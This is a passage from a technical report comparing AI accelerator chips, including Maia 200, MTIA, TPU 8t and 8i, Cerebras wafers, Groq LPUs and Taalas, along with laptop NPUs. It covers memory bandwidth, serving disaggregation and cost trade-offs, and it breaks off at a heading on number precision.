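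Microsoft strongly favored low-precision arithmetic in Maia 200's design. The chip does 10,100 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, half that at 8 bits and an eighth, about 1,260 trillion, at 16 bits. In *Maia 200*, Microsoft advertises three times the 4-bit performance of Trainium3 and a higher 8-bit rate than Ironwood. Both claims are true, but they rely on the formats that suit Maia best. At 8 bits, Maia is only twice as fast as Trainium3 and about 9% faster than Ironwood, and at 16 bits it has only 55% of Ironwood's speed.

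Microsoft also saved money on the network by using ordinary Ethernet switches to connect up to 6,144 chips, with direct links within groups of four. It could do this because inference needs less communication between distant chips than training does. Microsoft introduced the chip in January 2026 and planned to use it for several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its Foundry service for developers and its Copilot assistant. Microsoft said the chip delivered 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware then in its data centres, but did not name that hardware.

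Meta originally built its MTIA chips for the recommendation models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. By March 2026 it had deployed hundreds of thousands of the chips. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes how the company adapted the design for generative AI. The bandwidths below are calculated from Meta's percentages and the MTIA 300 figure in Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years*, which is also the source of the power figures.

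| Chip | Main work | HBM bandwidth | Power | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | 6.1 TB/s | 800 W | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Recommendation and generative AI | 9.2 TB/s | 1,200 W | Laboratory tests complete |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | 18.5 TB/s | 1,400 W | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | 27.7 TB/s | 1,700 W | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

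An MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet with a grid of small processors. Each processor has a matrix engine, two vector cores, local memory and its own DMA engine. Meta kept this structure for the MTIA 400 and MTIA 450. It doubled the number of compute chiplets for the MTIA 400, and for the MTIA 450 it doubled the memory bandwidth and added circuits to speed up softmax.

In March, Meta described the MTIA 450's bandwidth as much higher than that of leading commercial chips. Rubin and AMD's MI455X have since overtaken it, before Meta's planned date for mass deployment. Meta has also struggled to build a chip that can train large generative models, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

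### Whether a fixed design ages badly

The GPU makers' main objection is that models change faster than chips. Google needs two to three years to design and deploy a TPU, and its carbon accounting assumes six years of service. The designers therefore have to guess up to nine years ahead what the chip will be running.

Google's TPU workload has changed greatly since 2016, when simple networks of fully connected layers made up 61% of it and recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, made up 29%. Recurrent networks have since fallen below 0.5%. Transformers reached 21% in 2019, 60% in 2022 and 74% in 2026, although the last figure covers only training chips.

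Google replies that the TPU's design survived all of this. Jouppi and colleagues say that the block diagram of TPU v2, which predates the transformer's rise, still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood. Google made the parts larger and added more of them, but kept two cores with matrix, vector and scalar units, HBM and software-managed memory. Optimisations its programmers wrote for one generation therefore carried over to the next.

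This is strong evidence that the basic layout suits more than one kind of model, at least among those that are mostly matrix multiplication. But Google is the most favourable case, because its researchers develop models with TPUs in mind, and some of the fit may come from how the models are designed. Other designs did not last. Intel bought the chip start-up Nervana in 2016, within months of Google announcing the TPU, and dropped Nervana's chips in 2020.

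A chip's memory capacity and speed become outdated sooner than its basic design. A TPU v2 has the right kinds of parts for Llama 3 70B, but holding the model's 16-bit weights would take nine of the chips. NVIDIA's more programmable V100, from the same year, also launched with 16 gigabytes, so programmability would not have removed the memory limit. In *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, a 2021 paper about an inference chip, Jouppi and other Google engineers estimated that models' demand for memory and arithmetic grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, demand more than triples during a three-year design project, so they advised leaving spare capacity. They also found that inference for some applications needed floating-point arithmetic, which the first TPU could not do.

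Meta accepts more of the objection than Google does, saying that workloads may have shifted substantially by the time a chip reaches production, often two years after design began. Its answer is to release a new chip about every six months by replacing individual chiplets and keeping the same racks. That shortens the wait for a better chip but doesn't improve the ones already installed. When Meta made this argument, only one of its four newest chips, the MTIA 300, was in production.

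Cloud companies can also limit the risk by continuing to buy GPUs. They can move large, stable workloads to their own chips and leave new or unusual models on NVIDIA's. According to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon plans to install another 2 million NVIDIA GPUs over the next two years, partly because customers ask for them. A custom chip that can't run next year's models is much less of a problem for a company that also owns GPUs, as long as enough of this year's models stay in use to pay for the chip.

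## The case for keeping models in on-chip memory

The cloud companies' chips keep a model's weights in HBM, as GPUs do, so in decode they also wait for memory. Cerebras and Groq instead hold the weights in SRAM and use no HBM. Their chips can read everything they store in a few microseconds, while a Rubin GPU takes more than 10 milliseconds. But each chip stores very little, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights needs 23 of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or 2,000 of Groq's.

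Keeping models in on-chip memory only makes sense if customers will pay for speed, and some do. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was originally 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI has committed to 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity by 2028, but it also has a financial interest in Cerebras because it could end up owning up to 12% of the company.

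### A whole wafer as one chip

Chipmakers print many copies of a die on a silicon wafer and then saw them apart, mainly because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, Cerebras's 46,225-square-millimetre chip would have about 46 defects, and by the yield formula, the chance of it having none would be about 1 in 10²⁰. Large square dies also waste more space at the edge of a round wafer, as HyperAccel's *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself Part 5* points out.

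Cerebras prints the same die pattern 84 times on a wafer, in a 12 by 7 grid, and joins the dies into a single mesh by running wires across the strips where the saw would normally cut. To tolerate defects, it prints 970,000 cores and uses 900,000 of them. Each core is about 0.05 square millimetres, so a defect that disables one wastes roughly a hundredth as much silicon as a defect that disables a multiprocessor on an H100. Cerebras also orders new masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, so that the wires go around the bad cores. Xie and colleagues say that nearly every wafer is usable, but that the masks add substantially to a wafer price of about $20,000.

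Small cores have less room for matrix engines. Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for its WSE-3 chip, but that figure applies only if the chip can skip seven of every eight multiplications. Without skipping any, the chip performs about 15,600 trillion operations per second. Per square millimetre, that is a little over a quarter of the H100's rate.

A WSE-3 uses about 25 kilowatts. At roughly 1 volt, that means about 300 amperes for each of the 84 dies, so Cerebras supplies the power from behind the circuit board, with one converter per die. Silicon and circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the difference could crack a conventional package, so Cerebras puts a flexible connector between them. It presses a polished, water-cooled copper plate against the other face of the wafer, loosely enough for the two to slide. The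 water has to arrive at about 21 °C, while NVIDIA's racks accept 45 °C, so operators of Cerebras systems need more refrigeration.

The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, came out in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists the same 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM as before, but twice the bandwidth, at 43.2 petabytes (43,200 terabytes) per second. Cerebras achieved this by doubling the clock speed, and power use roughly doubled too. The ridge point is about 0.7 operations per byte, so a single request with 16-bit weights can in principle keep the arithmetic units busy.

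### When the model does not fit on a wafer

For training, Cerebras can keep the weights in external memory and stream them onto the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer holds the intermediate results and sends gradients to the external system, which updates the weights. Cerebras offers up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory and says this is enough to train models with 24 trillion weights.

Streaming weights works for training because each transferred weight is used for a large batch of tokens. The WSE-3 Turbo's outside connection carries 300 gigabytes per second, so the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B take about half a second to arrive. Training on a batch of 4 million tokens would take one wafer at least 54 seconds, so even several transfers per batch add little time. In decode, the weights would have to be transferred again for each token a user receives, which would limit each user to about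 two tokens per second.

For inference, Cerebras splits the model by layers across several wafers, and each wafer passes only its layer outputs to the next. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Llama 3 70B runs on four WSE-3 wafers. The layer output each wafer passes on for one token is about 16 kilobytes, which takes far less time to send than the 2 or 3 microseconds of delay on each link.

### Groq's compiled schedule

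Groq makes chips of ordinary size, called language processing units (LPUs), and connects hundreds of them. An LPU has no HBM and no caches. The compiler decides in advance, to the clock cycle, when each piece of data will move and which link it will use.

This matters because splitting a layer across many chips requires many small transfers. On most networks, a chip has to request the data, wait for confirmation and perhaps queue behind other traffic. NVIDIA, which now sells the LPU, says Groq's chips skip these steps. One LPU sends data in the cycle it is ready, and the next uses it in the cycle it arrives. They exchange results in 320-byte pieces, so a transfer can start before the whole multiplication has finished. Each LPU also forwards data for others, so the system needs no separate switches.

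A fixed schedule is harder to keep when the work depends on the data, as in a mixture-of-experts model, or when the LPUs exchange data with GPUs, whose timing varies. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate programmable chip that connects the LPUs to the GPUs.

The following table compares the current chips. For Rubin it uses the bandwidth in NVIDIA's current specification, 19.2 terabytes per second, rather than the 22 that the company announced earlier. The last two columns count only the weights of a 70-billion-weight model:

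| Chip | Memory for the model | Bandwidth | Time to read it all | Chips at 8 bits | Chips at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | 1 | 1 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | 44 GB SRAM | 43,200 TB/s | 1 µs | 2 | 4 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | 3.3 µs | 140 | 280 |

NVIDIA puts 256 LPUs in a rack, which is too few to hold the 16-bit version of Llama 3 70B. The cache for a single 128,000-token conversation with the model would need another 86 LPUs.

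Other companies have tried similar designs. Graphcore, a British start-up that SoftBank bought in 2024, built chips with about 900 megabytes of SRAM and no HBM. SambaNova, an American start-up, combines SRAM with HBM and ordinary DDR memory, giving up some speed for more capacity.

### What NVIDIA did with Groq

In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license Groq's technology and hired most of its engineers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) cites a reported price of $20 billion. NVIDIA unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026, and according to StorageReview, the new LPX rack replaced one NVIDIA had planned around its own Rubin CPX chip. NVIDIA announced full production in August, with the cloud company Nebius as the first adopter.

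The LPUs can work with Rubin GPUs in three ways. They can do all of decode after the GPUs have read the prompt, compute only the feed-forward blocks while the GPUs compute attention and store the cache, or run a small model that drafts tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check. The deal is good evidence that HBM alone doesn't serve the fastest part of the market well, since NVIDIA had good reason to prefer selling more GPUs. But in the last two arrangements, the GPUs still handle the largest demands on memory.

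### Fixing the model in silicon

Some start-ups have specialised further. In 2024 Etched, a Californian company, announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. The company claimed that a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens per second on Llama 70B across all users. Sohu uses HBM and can load new weights, so its owner could switch to another transformer.

Taalas, a Toronto company, builds a single model's weights into the chip. Read-only memory formed during manufacturing stores the weights, and a smaller amount of SRAM holds the KV cache. The company's first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B and has 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than seven per weight, including those that do the arithmetic, whereas SRAM normally needs six transistors to store a single bit.

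In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user, measured in Taalas's own laboratory. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a Taalas contractor, puts Cerebras at about 2,000 on the same model and Groq's earlier chip at about 600. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Taalas compressed the model's weights to 3 and 6 bits, which Bajic acknowledges made the answers worse. The second-generation HC2 will use standard 4-bit numbers.

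When the model changes, the owner has to buy new chips. Small adjustments don't require new chips, because the SRAM can hold adapters, which are compact sets of extra weights. For larger changes, Taalas modifies two of the chip's more than 100 layers, which SiliconANGLE says takes about two months. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 came out.

Large models are harder to keep in on-chip memory. HC2 should hold 20 billion weights, so a trillion would take 50 chips. 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026) compares this with at least 2,000 Groq LPUs, but that figure is for 8-bit weights. At HC2's 4 bits, 1,000 would be enough. Each of the 50 HC2 chips would also need its own version of the two layers because it would hold different weights, while Groq's chips are all identical.

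AMD is pursuing the idea through its purchase of Taalas, which it completed on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions (박, 2026). It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

### Independent measurements

The testing company Artificial Analysis measured an LPX rack in August 2026, on a system that NVIDIA had set up in its own data centre. SemiAnalysis tested GPUs in its InferenceX benchmark, using a different model:

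| System | Model | Input tokens | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX rack | Gemma 4 31B | 100,000 | 3,431 |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | Gemma 4 31B | 10,000 | 3,382 |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, 744 billion weights | 8,000 | 340 |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, 744 billion weights | 1,000 | 494 |
| GB300 rack, usual software | GLM-5, 744 billion weights | 8,000 | 181 |

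NVIDIA says the LPX result was four times as fast as the nearest alternative, which ServeTheHome takes to be a Cerebras CS-3, built around the older WSE-3. That would put the CS-3 at around 860. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that the newer CS-4 will reach nearly 4,000 on leading models.

The gap between the LPX and the GPUs is about seven- to tenfold. GLM-5 is a mixture of experts that uses about 40 billion weights per token, so the two models require a similar amount of arithmetic, but they need very different amounts of memory. At 8 bits, GLM-5 would take up six LPX racks or 17 wafers, while the eight B200s can hold it and still have memory free.

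These results also show that memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit at such speeds. The LPX rack took about 290 microseconds per token, but reading all its SRAM takes only 3.3 microseconds. The rest must go mostly to communication, arithmetic and steps that have to wait for earlier ones. The GPUs used at most a third of their bandwidth, which Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, attribute to the time spent starting and synchronising many separate kernels. TileRT avoids much of that delay by compiling the whole decode process into one kernel that stays on the GPU. It serves only one request at a time, but Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for their fast services.

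There is less evidence on cost. NVIDIA cites an InferenceX result of $0.123 per million tokens for a GB300 rack at 116 tokens per second per user. There seems to be no comparable independent figure for Cerebras or Groq. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3, including a server that stores caches, cost $450,000 after recent rises in memory prices.

### Capacity, long contexts and throughput

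The main objection is that memory capacity determines how many users can share a machine. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 CS-3 systems cost about as much as five GB300 racks. The CS-3 wafers hold about 1 terabyte in total, and the racks hold 100 terabytes.

Long contexts make the shortage worse. SemiAnalysis collected 432,000 requests from coding assistants and found a median input of about 96,000 tokens. Almost half of the requests exceeded 128,000 tokens, which was then the limit on Cerebras's public service. Xie and colleagues estimate that a customer needs at least 20 wafers to run DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, with a context of a million tokens, and about 40 wafers to handle 256 such requests at once. Forty wafers would cost more than $20 million. Splitting the model by layers also means that at least 20 requests, each with its own cache, must be in progress to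 keep 20 wafers busy.

Newer models compress the KV cache, which helps Cerebras considerably. The LPX rack was as fast at 100,000 tokens as at 10,000, so a long context doesn't have to slow an SRAM machine if the cache fits in its memory. Both companies also propose leaving the cache on HBM chips, and Cerebras is working with AMD and Amazon on such combinations. This solves much of the capacity problem, but the buyer has to choose the ratio of fast chips to GPUs in advance. Shan and colleagues point out that a company with only GPUs can change the split in software.

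GPUs also produce far more tokens in total when users can wait, and NVIDIA projects that total efficiency will fall as LPUs take over more of the work. But GPUs lose efficiency quickly when each user needs faster output. In one InferenceX configuration, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. An SRAM machine only has to beat the lower total to be worthwhile for fast services.

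### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

Cerebras's first wafer, made on a 16 nm process, held 18 gigabytes of SRAM. The second, at 7 nm, held 40 gigabytes. The third, at 5 nm, held only 44, although the number of transistors for logic rose by about half. SRAM cells in TSMC's most common 3 nm process are no smaller than those in its 5 nm process. Xie and colleagues expect little improvement at 2 nm, so Cerebras can add SRAM to a wafer only by giving up cores.

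One way to add capacity is to stack memory on top of the chip. NVIDIA plans to do this with extra SRAM on a later Groq chip, the LP40. Cerebras is exploring bonding a wafer of DRAM to its own wafer. This would add far more capacity, but the DRAM would have to withstand the heat and stress of a whole wafer. Until that works, Cerebras can raise speed more easily than capacity, as it did with the WSE-3 Turbo.

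Cerebras's chips are also short of outside bandwidth, because all 84 patterns on the wafer have to be identical. Any link circuits added at the edge would also have to be printed in the middle, where they would be useless. The company says that inference doesn't need more bandwidth. That is reasonable for layer outputs, but moving the 43-gigabyte cache of one long Llama 3 70B conversation onto a WSE-3 Turbo would take about 140 milliseconds.

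### What would settle the dispute

The most useful comparison of SRAM machines and GPUs would measure the cost per million tokens at the same speed per user, using the same large model and number format. SemiAnalysis also recommends comparing systems at the same speed. The test should use long contexts and many simultaneous users, and the cost should include any GPUs that work alongside the SRAM chips. SemiAnalysis is developing a suitable workload, AgentX, which replays real coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens. If SRAM machines are cheaper only above, say, 500 tokens per second per user, their market depends on how many customers will pay for that speed, but if they are cheaper even at 100, they could also replace GPUs in ordinary chat and coding services.

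## Do training, serving and phones need different chips?

Training and prefill rely mostly on a chip's arithmetic units, while decode relies mostly on its memory. A chip built to do all of them well therefore has expensive parts that sit partly idle during each job. Some designers conclude that each job should have its own chip. Others favour general chips because they can take whatever work there is, whereas a specialised chip sits idle when there isn't enough of its own kind of work.

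*SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) estimated the waste by simulating an H100 running BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. Cutting the chip's memory bandwidth by 40% slowed prefill by only 17%, and halving its arithmetic capacity slowed decode by only 22%. The paper then proposed a chip for each phase. The prefill chip has larger systolic arrays and GDDR, the cheaper memory used on graphics cards. In simulation, it was 8% faster than the H100 at prefill and its hardware cost 52% less. The decode chip has less arithmetic capacity, but it reached 97% of the H100's decode speed with a 28% lower TDP. Clusters that combined the two cost 19–41% less than the baseline clusters for the same performance. Nobody has built these chips, so the savings depend on estimates of what each part would cost.

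### Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i

Google has gone further than other large chip designers by announcing separate training and serving chips in the same generation. The specifications come from Gupta and Mugazambi, and the ridge points are the 4-bit rates divided by the bandwidths:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Large-scale pre-training | Serving and post-training |
| 4-bit operations per second | 12,600 trillion | 10,100 trillion |
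| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Ridge point | 1,930 operations per byte | 1,170 operations per byte |
| Longest route among 1,024 chips | 16 hops | 7 hops |

With 4-bit weights, the 8i needs a batch of about 290 requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 8t about 480.

In practice, memory often runs out first. With Llama 3 70B at 4-bit weights, a 16-bit cache and 4,000 tokens of context per user, an 8i has room for 193 users and an 8t for 138. Both chips take about 33 milliseconds to read their full memory, so each user gets tokens at about the same speed, but the 8i produces 38% more tokens in total. In training with large batches, where arithmetic is the limit, the 8t is up to 25% faster.

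By these figures, an 8t can sit idle 20% of the time and still do as much training as an 8i that runs constantly. For serving, an 8i can be idle 28% of the time and still match a constantly running 8t. The estimate leaves out prices and the differences in SRAM and networks. It also treats idle time as a total loss, which is too harsh. Amin Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads, so a chip without its usual work need not sit idle.

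At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Google's engineers said they designed separate chips for training and inference to avoid "dark silicon", circuitry that takes up area and part of the power budget without contributing to the job (ServeTheHome, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). The training chip, the 8t, has six stacks of HBM and the inference chip, the 8i, has eight, so Google also avoids paying for memory that training would not use.

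Vahdat says Google sized the extra SRAM for the KV caches of reasoning models, so that a model's working data can stay on the chip. But 384 megabytes would hold only about 1,200 tokens of Llama 3 70B's cache, so the claim can be true only for models with much more compact caches, or when many chips share one cache.

### Why the networks differ

The TPU 8t keeps the three-dimensional torus network of earlier training TPUs. With 1,024 chips in an 8 by 8 by 16 grid, a message travels at most halfway round the ring in each dimension, so the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Routes of this length are no great drawback in training, and the network scales to 9,600 chips.

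For the 8i, Google designed a network called Boardfly. Each board has four chips in a ring. Eight boards form a group, with a direct link between every two boards, and optical links connect up to 36 groups in the same way. No chip is more than seven hops from any other. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat as saying the company's usual way of connecting chips suited high throughput but not low latency.

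The shorter routes help most with mixtures of experts. In DeepSeek-V3, each token travels to its experts and back in each of 58 layers, making 116 trips. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, assumes a delay of 0.5 to 2 microseconds per hop on fast links. At 0.5 microseconds, the longest routes would add 0.93 milliseconds per token on the torus and 0.41 milliseconds on Boardfly. The same saving would matter little in training, because a training step takes far longer and can overlap much of its communication with arithmetic.

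The 8i also has a unit that adds up partial results from different cores. It sits on the input/output die, next to the links, so the data doesn't have to travel to a compute die first. Google says this makes such operations up to five times as fast on the chip.

### TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems on 9 November 2026. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, for work with very long contexts. It doubles the 8i's arithmetic throughput, SRAM and memory bandwidth, so its ridge point is the same. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* derives about 20,200 trillion 4-bit operations and 17.2 terabytes per second from Google's statement. The memory capacity is less certain, because Dotson (2026) writes in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* that the high-bandwidth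 memory doubles, while Google Cloud states only that the bandwidth doubles.

The 8tx is for customers who need to keep their data confidential while a model processes it. It uses the same silicon as the 8t, with AMD host processors and the Boardfly network, and Google recommends it for inference and small-scale training. Google will therefore sell its training chip for serving too, apparently after changing only the network and the host. This suggests that the silicon is less specialised than the names imply.

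### Prefill and decode on separate servers

Operators can also run the two phases of serving on separate servers. When one server does both, a long prompt delays other users' answers. Reading an 8,000-token prompt takes Llama 3 70B about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, or more than a second at an H200's peak 16-bit speed. If the chip processes the whole prompt at once, its other users get no tokens during that time.

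With separate servers, a request goes through these steps:

1. A prefill server reads the prompt and produces the KV cache and the first token.
2. It sends the cache over the network to a decode server.
3. The decode server adds the request to its batch and generates the rest of the answer.

The cache for the 8,000-token prompt is 2.6 gigabytes, which takes 52 milliseconds to send over one H100's network link at 50 gigabytes per second. Software can hide most of this delay by sending each layer's part as soon as it is ready. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study based on simulations, concluded that existing data-centre networks are fast enough.

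The reported gains vary widely. *DistServe* (Zhong et al., 2024) reported up to 7.4 times as many requests per GPU, counting only those answered within set time limits. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) cites 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost for Splitwise, another early system. It adds that separating the phases gives direct control over how long users wait but does not by itself raise throughput. The larger gains come from tuning the whole system, including batch sizes and how the model is divided among chips.

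The gain from disaggregation depends heavily on prompt length. In *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated systems with equal power and found a gain of up to 1.82 times for AI agents, which reread long histories, but only 1.29 times for ordinary chat. Mitra and colleagues likewise found the largest benefits with long prompts and with models of more than 10 billion weights.

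Separation can also make users wait longer for an answer to begin. In tests reported in *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025), the first token came later in every configuration with separate servers, because only some of the machines could process prompts, so requests queued for them. The main alternative is to keep both phases on one server and cut each prompt into pieces. The server processes one piece alongside each decode step, using arithmetic capacity that decode would leave idle.

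### Should the two phases use different chips?

All of this works with identical GPUs, but Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, argue that separate serving can reach its full potential only with hardware specialised for each phase. They were writing about Rubin CPX, a prefill chip that NVIDIA announced in September 2025, with a single compute die and GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. The Decoder put its manufacturing cost at about a quarter of the flagship Rubin's.

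NVIDIA has not followed through so far. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March that the chip was missing from the company's plans. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo later said that NVIDIA had revived the project for production in early 2027. But HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported in November that NVIDIA had confirmed the cancellation, and it is unclear whether this covers the revived version. Kuo described that version as having 168 gigabytes of HBM4, nearly the arithmetic rate of a standard Rubin and the same maximum power. It would resemble a standard Rubin with less memory much more than it would the cheap chip of 2025.

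There is fairly strong evidence that decode needs a different balance of memory bandwidth and arithmetic from prefill. In Hadidi's model, doubling the memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39–49%, while doubling the arithmetic throughput cut it by at most 1.8%. But giving prefill and decode fixed pools of servers takes more servers in total, because demand shifts between the two. If prefill needs 25% of a shared pool at some times and 42% at others, decode needs between 58% and 75%. Fixed pools have to cover both peaks, 42% for prefill and 75% for decode, which adds up to 117% of the shared pool.

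That is close to the worst case in *Crossflow* (Xu, Ardestani and colleagues, 2026), which found that fixed pools would leave 11–17% of capacity unused in four services at Meta. In a public record of agent traffic, the ratio of new input to output varied by a factor of 24.5 within a typical day. Changing how the paper's test cluster was divided took 11 to 17 minutes, too slow to follow demand that shifts within a minute.

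Their remedy is to let decode servers take on some prefill work when they have spare capacity. On servers with NVIDIA's GB300, this raised throughput by 16–17% on average over fixed pools, and by up to 43% under heavy load, though it slowed decode slightly. This is the best evidence for general chips, because it is a measurement and the method needs every server to be good at both jobs. A decode chip with little arithmetic capacity could take on less prefill work.

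Specialised chips can keep some of that flexibility. Each of Zhang and colleagues' chips can run either phase, and their simulated clusters still cost 11–43% less than the baseline after a change of model or workload. Hadidi also tested the effect of committing to a design before knowing which models it will run. The median loss was 36% of useful output, but resizing the pools and dividing the model differently on the same hardware reduced it to 9%. Most of the loss therefore came from how the work was divided rather than from the chips.

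### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning combines the work of training and serving. Developers use it after pre-training to improve reasoning and tool use. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers token by token is the same work as decode in a chat service.

Generation uses two operations per weight and training uses six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. But at MatX's typical efficiencies of 10% for generation and 70% for training, generation would take about 70% of the chip time. That share varies with batch size and answer length, but a chip designed purely for training could be the wrong one for the work that takes most of the time.

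Google Cloud describes the 8i as suited to inference and reinforcement learning, leaving pre-training to the 8t. A developer could also split reinforcement learning between the two, generating answers on 8i chips and updating the weights on 8t chips. The new weights would then have to cross the network after each update, and whichever group finished first might have to wait for the other. With one type of chip, the developer can move machines from one group to the other as the answers get longer.

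### Why most makers sell one chip for both

NVIDIA and AMD sell to customers whose workloads differ and change over time. A company may buy GPUs to train a model and use them a few years later to serve one. Google can specialise more easily because it uses many of its own chips. Amazon, however, has merged its separate inference line into Trainium. ServeTheHome describes the large cloud companies other than Google as designing chips only for inference and buying hardware for training, which fits Microsoft's Maia but not Trainium.

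A general chip can also beat a specialised one at the task it was designed for by having more of everything. Rubin's ridge point at 4 bits is about 1,820 operations per byte, close to the 8t's, so on paper it has the balance of a training chip. But it has more than twice the 8i's memory bandwidth, so it should decode faster than the 8i, which has to make up for this with a lower price or lower power. Google says the 8i offers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood, but Ironwood is an older chip, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having two designs.

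### Phones and laptops

A phone serves one user, can draw only a few watts and has no HBM. Its CPU, GPU and neural processing unit (NPU) usually share one die and one pool of low-power DRAM. The NPU is a small AI accelerator, with a matrix engine, some SRAM and a unit that copies data in and out. It handles jobs such as recognising speech or blurring the background of a video call, using less energy than the CPU or GPU would. Makers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit integers. Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS for the PCs it brands Copilot+.

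This figure predicts text speed poorly because generating text for one person is the case in which memory matters most. Consider a phone whose memory has 64 data lines, each carrying 9.6 gigabits per second. Its bandwidth is 76.8 gigabytes per second, 1/250 of Rubin's. A model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and the chip reads all of it for every token:

76.8 ÷ 1.5 = 51 tokens per second at most

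Reading the weights takes 19.5 milliseconds per token, while a 40-TOPS NPU running at its peak rate can do the 6 billion operations in 0.15 milliseconds. Doubling the NPU's rating would therefore leave the limit at 51 tokens per second.

Faster memory would help, but it uses power. If reading one bit takes 4 picojoules, running this memory at full speed takes about 2.5 watts, a large part of what a phone can sustain without getting hot. The model also has to share space in this memory with the operating system and other apps.

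Laptops have the same limits at a larger scale. The table compares chips that Apple, Qualcomm and Intel announced in 2025, using an 8-billion-weight model that takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits:

| Laptop chip | NPU rating | Memory bandwidth | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 | not published | 153 GB/s | 38 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite | 80 TOPS | 152 GB/s | 38 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | 80 TOPS | 228 GB/s | 57 |
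| Intel Core Ultra Series 3, fastest version | 50 TOPS | 154 GB/s | 38 |

Qualcomm's X2 Elite has an NPU rating 60% higher than Intel's but the same limit on how fast it can generate text. The Extreme version has the same NPU rating, but its wider connection to memory raises that limit by 50%.

The rating does matter for reading a prompt. A 2,000-token prompt takes 32 trillion operations on this model, which an NPU would finish in 0.64 seconds at 50 TOPS or 0.4 seconds at 80 if it could sustain its peak. The GPU is often a better choice for reading the prompt. Intel rates the GPU in its chip at 120 TOPS, and Apple added matrix units to each GPU core of the M5. Moving decode to the GPU gains little, because the GPU and the NPU read from the same memory.

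Long conversations slow a laptop down further. With Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens of context add about a gigabyte of cache to the data read for each token, which lowers the limit from 38 to about 30 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model can raise the limit. One with 30 billion weights that uses 3 billion per token needs 15 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits but reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token, so its limit on these laptops would be 100 tokens per second or more.

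## How few bits per number are enough?

The laptop speeds above assume 4 bits per weight. At 16 bits, Apple's M5 would generate at most about 10 tokens per second from the same model instead of 38. Shorter numbers also speed up arithmetic. Rubin is almost nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so almost every number has a rounding error. Designers disagree about how much error a model can tolerate.

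### Range and precision

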